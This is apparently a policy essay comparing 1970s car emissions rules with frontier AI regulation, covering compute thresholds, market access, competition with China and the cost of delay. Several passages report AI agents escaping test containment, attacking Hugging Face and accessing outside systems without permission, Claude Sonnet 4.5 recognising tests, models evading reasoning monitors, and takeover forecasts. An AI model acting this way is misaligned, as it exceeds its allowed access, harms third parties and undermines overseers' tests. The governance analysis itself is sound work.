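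AI models are making existing tests obsolete, but so far they are less able to design new ones. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after 14 months, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

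### Thresholds based on computing power

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and most attempts so far have done so by the computing power used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and attaches extra duties to such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. California's legislature chose the same number for SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

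Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research showed that models become dangerous at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Supporters of SB 1047 meant the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, was much smaller than the leading models but beat many of them at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a threshold based on training does not count.

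More efficient training would weaken the threshold further. If, for example, developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a model as capable as one that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both the European and American thresholds. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would push many ordinary models above the threshold. SB 1047's sponsors tried to limit this by covering only models whose training also cost at least $100 million.

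Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a better design, then using that design to train a new model below the threshold. A legislature could settle each of these questions, but a developer could benefit from any answer that left its model just below the threshold.

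That incentive would be stronger under a forcing rule than under a duty to file reports. If crossing the threshold meant having to provide safety evidence that nobody knows how to produce, developers would have a strong reason to stay below it by getting more ability out of less computing power. The rule would then force advances in efficient training instead of safety assurance.

### Whether evidence carries over to the next model

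A developer that showed one model was safe would soon have to start again with another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath. METR says measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, which fits into such a gap. But a safety case that took a year to build would describe a model its developer had already replaced, unless the law also slowed releases with a waiting period.

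Three million clean trials of one model could be added to its successor's total only if the developer had reason to think that further training had not changed the relevant behaviour. Sometimes training does change it. Once Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognising tests, the results of Anthropic's existing alignment tests no longer meant the same thing, although the procedure was the same.

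Methods seem to carry over to new models better than results do. The training methods that AI agents found for Chen and colleagues also worked on larger models. A forcing rule could therefore produce lasting methods even if each model needed fresh evidence, much as Corning could use its slotted die for one car after another. But a new ability can also undermine a method. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are less useful for Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

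### Hazards that nobody listed

In 1970 Congress limited three pollutants in car exhaust. It left out carbon dioxide, which was already in the exhaust but became a major concern only later. New AI abilities, by contrast, can create hazards that did not exist when legislators wrote the standard. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. The models of 2023 mostly answered questions, so a regulator listing hazards that year would have had little reason to include hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers.

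A broadly worded standard avoids this problem and lasts longer. A limit on the risk of human extinction, as in Miotti's plan, or on the probability of mass deaths, as in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, covers even hazards that nobody has thought of. But the evidence that a developer meets the limit still has to come from tests for particular hazards, and developers can't test for hazards they haven't identified. This makes it harder for them to know when they have met a broad standard.

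### Letting the rule change with the technology

The simplest remedy is to let an agency update the rule. Albergotti argues that AI laws become outdated almost immediately and that lawmakers should be willing to change them. The EU's law already requires the European Commission to revise the law's criteria as technology advances. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be enough, because training compute will become a worse guide to danger however often an agency changes the threshold.

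Flexibility has another drawback for a forcing rule. An agency that could change which models count as frontier models would invite the kind of resistance that NHTSA met over airbags. A legislature could let the agency extend the rule to more models but not exempt any, although the agency would then be unable to correct a threshold that covered too many.

Another remedy is to make duties depend on what a model can do. This needs a reliable measurement, and estimates can shift when the test changes. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A duty that began at three hours would have applied to GPT-5 only under the new tasks. The revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval of just under three hours to about twelve.

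Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind. Anthropic will treat AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

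In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same investigation that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily determine which account is right. If legal duties had begun at a factor of two, a company could have disputed them in court with a reasonable argument.

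LawAI suggests that rules take effect only once AI can do much of the work of compliance. Its example is a ban on exporting neural networks with certain risky abilities. The ban would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the networks it covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, for at most $10,000 per model. This would spare legislators from guessing a date. But it is technology-following, like California's approach in the early 1960s, and it would give companies that opposed the ban a reason not to build the system. LawAI acknowledges that an unwilling official could put off the finding.

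Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company. Their rules would apply to developers that pass a threshold such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research, and they expect to cover five to ten American firms this way. Regulators of banks and insurers work similarly because financial products also change quickly. The rules would then cover a small model like o1-mini, as well as risky activities inside the company that don't involve a particular model. California combined the two approaches in SB 53, enacted in 2025, which keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

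This is the best of the remedies for deciding who must comply, though it could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. It does not settle what a company must show. If a company has to show that each model is safe, its evidence will still go out of date. A duty to follow certain procedures could last through many models, but a company can follow good procedures and still release an unsafe model. Requiring procedures that companies already know how to carry out would also not force any new technology.

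### Tighter limits and changing scales

Car standards also changed repeatedly, and carmakers kept up. In 1990, for example, Congress voted to cut the nitrogen oxide limit for later cars from 1 gram per mile to 0.4. Hart counts the expectation of tighter rules among the conditions that encourage innovation.

Throughout those changes, a gram per mile meant nearly the same thing. An engineer whose car emitted 0.9 grams knew that the new limit required a further cut of more than half, and that the existing catalyst's reductions still counted towards it. Successive AI tests have no common unit, and no formula converts a score on one into a score on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved only 2 of 68 problems in a newer Epoch set based on open mathematical questions. If regulators had to replace a safety test each time models outgrew it, a developer that had nearly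 passed the old test would not know how far it was from passing the new one.

METR's time horizon is meant to be a lasting scale because it uses hours of human work, a unit that doesn't change as AI improves. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale also measures ability rather than safety, and a more able model may be more or less safe.

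The contrast with cars is one of degree, because the EPA also revised its driving test, though only after using the original version for more than 20 years.

Some AI safety goals could be measured on a more durable scale, such as Miotti's minimum cost to an attacker of breaking a model's safeguards. A regulator could estimate that cost by paying people to try to break them. If better AI made attacks cheaper, the same safeguards would start to fail the standard without anyone rewriting it, and the developer would know by how much. There is no comparable unit for what a model might do on its own initiative. Buhl and colleagues use a yearly probability of catastrophe, which would keep its meaning however much models changed, but nobody can measure it.

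## Market access, relocation and race pressure

A carmaker could not avoid the 1970 exhaust limits by moving its factory abroad. The law applied to any new car sold in or imported into the United States, and it exempted cars that American factories made only for export. Honda and Volvo therefore faced the same limits as Ford. A company could avoid the limits only by giving up its American customers, who bought most of the cars that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made.

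### Rules on products and rules on factories

Economists call a country a pollution haven if dirty industries move there to escape stricter rules elsewhere. The research suggests that some firms do move, but not many. The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review, cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. In a 2010 study, the economist Rema Hanna found that the Clean Air Act led the American multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%.

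Hanna studied the part of the law that limits pollution from factories. A chemical company could escape those limits by moving its plant abroad and still sell to American customers, but a carmaker could not have escaped the limits on car emissions that way. The research on pollution havens is mostly about rules on how firms make a product, and about rules that firms could afford to meet. A rule that stopped a company from operating would give it a much stronger reason to move.

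Proposals for AI include both kinds of rule. Miotti's plan, which would require a licence to train a model, is like a factory rule because a developer might avoid it by training in another country. A compulsory audit before release is like the exhaust limits because the developer would need to pass it wherever the model was trained.

### What a sales rule would miss

Like the exhaust limits, the EU's AI Act uses market access as leverage. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble suggests that a model may also fall outside the rules if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

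These exclusions would matter little for cars, which do almost all their damage after they are sold, but they matter for AI because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and no customer was involved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

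A developer can also use a model internally, for example to help build the next one. A strict sales rule might encourage this. If nobody could produce the evidence needed to sell a frontier model, a developer could keep its best model for internal research and sell weaker ones.

Openly released models are another gap. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it. The EU's AI Act can apply even to models that developers give away, and it exempts them from some duties only if they pose no systemic risk. Enforcement is harder because regulators could recall Volkswagen's cars but have no practical way to retrieve every copy of a released model.

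Keeping a product out of the country also protects people less with AI models than it did with cars. A car that fails the American test pollutes the air somewhere else, but a model banned from sale in the United States can still help someone abroad attack American computers. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models.

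A legislature could close part of the gap by making the right to sell depend on what a company does everywhere. A developer that wanted American customers would have to account for how it trained, tested and used all its models, including those it never released. Drug regulation works somewhat like this, since US inspectors visit foreign factories that make medicines for Americans. The approach would work on OpenAI or Google, which need American customers, but not on a foreign developer that sold only in its own country or on one that gave its models away.

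### Whether developers would leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company later opened offices in several European cities.

Two months earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority got what it wanted quickly, but OpenAI already knew how to make those changes.

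In 2024 Meta went beyond threats and withheld image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence for the openly released versions denied rights to people and companies based there. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it remained subject to the AI Act and continued to do business in Europe. The European Commission said that companies that didn't sign could expect closer scrutiny.

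These cases suggest that companies will hold back a particular product to avoid a rule but are reluctant to abandon a large market. None shows how a developer would respond to a standard it did not know how to meet. Such a standard would keep the developer's new models off the market even if the developer never threatened to leave. Voters and businesses that wanted the models would then press the legislature to relax the standard.

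An AI developer could move its training abroad to avoid a rule more easily than a carmaker could move a factory. It could rent computing power in a foreign data centre, control the training from its existing offices, and send the finished weights home as a file. A rule could prevent this by applying to the company instead of the data centre, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. To escape the rule, the company would then have to move its headquarters and probably much of its staff, and it would still need customers in the country it had left.

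An American developer that tried to train abroad would also need chips. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the US government can use export controls to influence where companies train frontier models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to such chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The government could use similar controls against the American developer. Carmakers in 1970 did not depend on any comparable component that the government could withhold. The controls would be less useful against a rival country that learned to make its own chips.

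Relocation is therefore a modest problem for an American rule on American companies, provided the rule covers the company as well as the place where it trains its models. A greater problem is that competitors may not face the same rule.

### Competition under one law

Employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and 1,386 of them had signed it by September. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. It also says that companies and countries both face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

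A national law can relieve much of the competitive pressure on companies. In an invented example, extra safety work costs a developer $200 million and delays its model's release, which loses it another $400 million of business to a faster rival. The work also saves it an expected $300 million by preventing accidents. If the developer acts alone, it gives up $600 million to save $300 million. If the law makes every rival do the same work, the developer keeps the $400 million of business and pays $200 million to save $300 million. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that requires safety work it would not do voluntarily.

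This reasoning assumes that companies know what work to do. Under a technology-forcing rule, they would instead race to satisfy the regulator first, since the winner might have the market to itself for a while. That race would improve safety only if making the model safe were the easiest way to pass the test.

Which companies a regulator targets also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a second company that adapts that AI for a particular use, such as medical advice. The developer invests in safety first, the second company then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

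A simple version shows how a rule can backfire. Let a be the safety level that the developer reaches and b the level of the final product. Each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety, and its costs are the square of the safety it adds:

Developer's gain = 2b − a<sup>2</sup>

Adapter's gain = 2b − (b − a)<sup>2</sup>

Without regulation, each company adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Both stop at 1 unit, so the product's safety reaches 2 units and each company gains 3.

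Now suppose that the regulator requires only the adapter to ensure a safety level of 1.6, below the product's current level of 2. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 1.6 even if the developer does nothing. The adapter would comply because it would still make a small profit. By not investing, the developer would save its whole cost and gain 3.2 instead of 3. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 1.6.

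| Minimum level required | Developer's level (a) | Final level (b) | Developer's gain | Adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 from the adapter | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 from the adapter | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.2 from the developer, 2.4 from the adapter | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 1.5 and 2. A lower minimum would not be worth exploiting, and a higher one makes the product safer than before, though at 2.5 the adapter only breaks even. The last row shows why both companies might welcome regulation. Each benefits from the other's safety work but, without a rule, ignores how its own work benefits the other, so a rule that commits both to do more leaves both better off. Laufer and colleagues find the same two effects in more general versions, in which the companies bargain over the revenue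 and also invest in performance.

A government that regulated only the hospitals and banks that use AI might therefore weaken the developers' own efforts. But the model doesn't include rival developers, so it cannot show how a rule would affect a race between them. It also assumes that everyone can measure safety and raise it by spending more. Those assumptions suit a filter for dangerous requests much better than they suit alignment.

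### The White House accord

The largest American developers have agreed on some common commitments without a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training as well as in use.
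- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, so it applies to some harms that a sales rule would miss. It also says companies should ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

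The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors' work has no deadline.

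Companies already know how to hire auditors and hold meetings, so these deadlines don't force them to develop new technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). An accord that every company will accept voluntarily is unlikely to include a standard that some of them might fail.

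The accord also does little to reassure a company that its rivals are being equally careful, because each company's auditors report to its own board. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, argues that every frontier company should have embedded evaluators, partly so that others can verify its commitments. It adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Like the carmakers' alleged pact, an agreement to slow down could protect the companies from competition.

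### Competition with China

American law cannot put the same pressure on a Chinese developer that does not sell in the United States as it puts on an American one. How much this matters depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures end in early 2025 and come from people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, so they may not reflect differences on harder work. By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the leading American models on the market.

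Opponents of strict rules see a narrow lead over China as a reason not to slow down. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In November 2026, Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

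Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it defeats itself, because if two countries each deregulate out of fear of the other, both end up less safe. The reasoning assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that rivals catch up within months, that well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that a race without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities to everyone, including the country's enemies.

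The argument is a convincing case against abandoning safeguards that companies already know how to provide, but a weaker defence of a technology-forcing rule. The environmental research that Abiri cites on competitiveness covers rules that companies could generally meet, so it is little guide to the effects of a standard that might keep new models off the market for years. The speed at which rivals catch up is also a reason against such a rule. A company with a six-month lead stays ahead if a safety requirement delays each model by two months, but the lead could disappear before anyone meets a requirement that has no known solution. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much a lead of a few months matters, which is also part of judging the harm from delay.

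A sales rule would reduce the lead over international competitors less than a rule on training, because developers could continue their research while they looked for evidence of safety. But it would leave internal use largely unregulated, and so miss some of the most serious risks.

The other possibility is to bring China under a similar standard. Countries have done this with a forcing rule before, in the Montreal Protocol. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country could not profit by refusing to join and supplying everyone else. But CFCs were physical goods that customs officers could inspect, and officials cannot stop model weights at a border in the same way. A comparable agreement on AI would need a way to check what each country was training.

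After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both sides. Wu (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps important.

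Bessent said on 11 November that the United States wanted to discuss the incident channel and exchange standards for testing models when the leaders met again in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). After that meeting, he announced a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports no agreement on how either country should test its models, and neither government has promised to keep unsafe models off the market.

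## What delay costs

In 1973, an appeals court reviewed the EPA's refusal to give carmakers an extra year. The judges could weigh the two possible mistakes because both had limited consequences. A wrong refusal might stop some companies from selling cars, and a wrong postponement would put another year of dirtier cars on the road. With AI safety assurance, one of the mistakes might be impossible to correct, and nobody knows how long the delay would last.

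### Two limited mistakes

People breathed dirtier air while the exhaust standards were delayed, but the first catalytic converters had already made most of the cut in emissions, so the delay affected only the rest. If Congress had held to its original dates, buyers would probably have paid more for cars with hastily designed controls.

Mott and colleagues estimated in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2002 that about 11,700 more Americans might have died of carbon monoxide poisoning from vehicles by 1998 if death rates had stayed at their level before catalytic converters. That is roughly 500 a year, and it leaves out deaths from smog. The EPA's 1997 review of the Clean Air Act estimated that compliance cost about $0.5 trillion from 1970 to 1990 and produced benefits worth $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion. Those figures include power plants, factories and the removal of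 lead from gasoline, so they don't isolate the effect of the exhaust limits. They do suggest that, for air pollution as a whole, delaying too long was a more expensive mistake than regulating too strictly.

The government could tighten a lax emissions limit for the next model year, and the dirtier cars already on the road eventually wore out. It could also relax a limit that was too strict, as Congress did for nitrogen oxides. These corrections could not undo earlier deaths, but the harm built up slowly enough for the government to respond.

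### What an AI rule would postpone

A rule that kept new frontier models off the market would postpone whatever good they could do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is even partly right, people will die because of a delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease has a small but growing risk of dying each day without an operation, and a much larger risk of dying during one. Whether to wait depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will become available. The analogy shows that waiting has its own risks. But the patient accepts the risk of surgery only for himself, whereas an AI developer would accept it for everyone, including healthy people.

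People would also go on using older models, which could be a safety problem if the newer ones were harder to trick or made fewer dangerous mistakes. Defenders would have to do without the newer models too, and AI is likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Meanwhile, a developer outside the rule could catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, by leaving them weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Both arguments suggest that a short delay would shrink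 the lead only slightly. They apply less well to a delay of many years, because a rival could use that time to build its own chips and find its own methods.

Writers also disagree about what happens when a delay ends. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a pause would probably frighten off investors and that restarting would be difficult. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers the possibility that developers would quickly make up the lost progress. That would require the restriction to end suddenly and progress to be able to return largely to where it would have been. The delay would then have held back progress less than it seemed to, but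 the return to rapid progress would be dangerous unless researchers had used the time well.

### Harm that nobody could undo

The main risk of not delaying is a catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over on the same timescale and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

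People could recover from losing hundreds of billions of dollars, though that is a very large loss. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and human extinction certainly would. A regulator that postponed exhaust limits could see the effect on air quality and try again, but one that let a sufficiently dangerous model through might not get another attempt.

### Comparing the two

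Suppose a rule delays a model by T years while its developer works on assurance. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance of catastrophe without assurance, p<sub>1</sub> the chance with it, and L the loss from a catastrophe. Let B be the benefit people forgo each year of the delay. Let r(T) be the chance that a rival releases a comparable model without assurance during the delay, and L′ the added loss if it does.

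Without the delay, the expected loss is p<sub>0</sub>·L. With it, the expected loss is p<sub>1</sub>·L + B·T + r(T)·L′. The delay is therefore worth it if:

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)·L > B·T + r(T)·L′

The table uses invented numbers. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a year without the new model as a loss of 5, and a rival getting there first as a loss of 300. The chance that a rival gets there first rises by five percentage points a year.

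| | Two-year delay | Six-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without assurance (p<sub>0</sub>) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance with assurance (p<sub>1</sub>) | 4% | 4% |
| Expected harm avoided | 60 | 60 |
| Benefits forgone (B·T) | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that a rival gets there first (r(T)) | 10% | 30% |
| Expected loss from the rival (r(T)·L′) | 30 | 90 |
| Total cost of delay | 40 | 120 |
| Decision | Delay | Do not delay |

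Only the length of the delay differs between the columns. Each year of delay means a loss of 20 units, so delay stops being worthwhile beyond three years. The quality of the assurance matters just as much. If the developer's evidence satisfied the regulator but lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, the delay would avoid 10 units of harm and would be worthwhile only if it lasted six months or less.

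Grace argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. The inequality partly supports this. If L and L′ were both a million times larger, the yearly benefits would hardly matter. But the answer would still change at about four years, because the loss from an unsafe rival would grow by the same factor as the loss from an unsafe developer at home. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be extinction therefore has little reason to worry about postponed benefits, but still has to worry about rivals.

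A company could limit that risk by making its delay conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company resumes training if others do not follow. This would cap how much of its lead it could lose, though Irving concedes that the company would have to judge its rivals' behaviour from ambiguous evidence.

A delay should also not be credited with safety gains that a developer could have made without one, so p<sub>0</sub> should be the chance of catastrophe that remains after the developer has done the safety work it could do without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In the model, moving computing power from customers to early safety work lowers an assumed 25% chance of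 catastrophe to 14%, and an assumed 75% chance to 51%, without postponing any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required gap between training a stronger model and using it to help build the next one. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a gap of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day waiting period.

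Companies already know how to comply with a mandatory waiting period, so it is not technology-forcing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The auditor would have to check how the developer used the model, but would not have to decide whether it was safe. A waiting period gives researchers a fixed amount of time for each model, set by law.

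The time gained overall is harder to work out, because the wait applies again to each new AI model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates it with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence.

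| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Lifland's figures are medians. He also estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The company's other research continues meanwhile.

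Waiting periods have a limited effect for a similar reason. As Gould and Bostock explain, researchers continue to use the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the newest one. To take an invented example, if the newest model would double the speed of research and a 60-day-old one would raise it 1.8 times, the wait reduces the speed of research by a tenth. If models later improve so fast that the newest would raise it sixfold and the older one only fourfold, the wait reduces it by a third. This is why the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait, and why it is greater for later milestones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplied the 14-day wait by six generations of models to get a total delay of 84 days. He assumed no progress during each wait, which helps explain why his figure is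 more than twice Gould and Bostock's.

Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, assumptions he considers generous. A real law might cover only large jumps in capability. The forecasts behind the model are also very uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the probability of AI speeding up progress as much as that report implies was below 4%.

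Other assumptions give very different dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value, which moved the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from the waiting period. The estimated delay might be more reliable than the dates, since an error in the starting forecast affects the results both with and without the wait. But a waiting period slows research only to the extent that new AI models were speeding it up. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing power researchers had for experiments. If he is right, the waiting period would slow research less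 than the table suggests.

A limit on that computing power might then do more. In a formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>, so halving the computing power would cut progress by about 27%. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would gain a year. They also think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

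### A delay with no known end

How long assurance would take depends on how much of it people want. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the research. These estimates are partly about different goals, since a large reduction can still leave a serious risk. Neither is broken down into steps with a duration for each. The modelled 126 days would be much shorter than either estimate.

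A forcing rule that demanded strong assurance would need the longer time, and perhaps more. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, T has no known upper limit, and the regulator can't tell whether the first or second column of the comparison applies.

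Deciding one step at a time does not solve this. Suppose researchers say assurance is two years away, and say the same after two years and after four. With the invented numbers above, each two-year delay looks worthwhile because it loses 40 units and is expected to prevent a loss of 60. The three delays together lose 120, twice what the assurance would have been worth.

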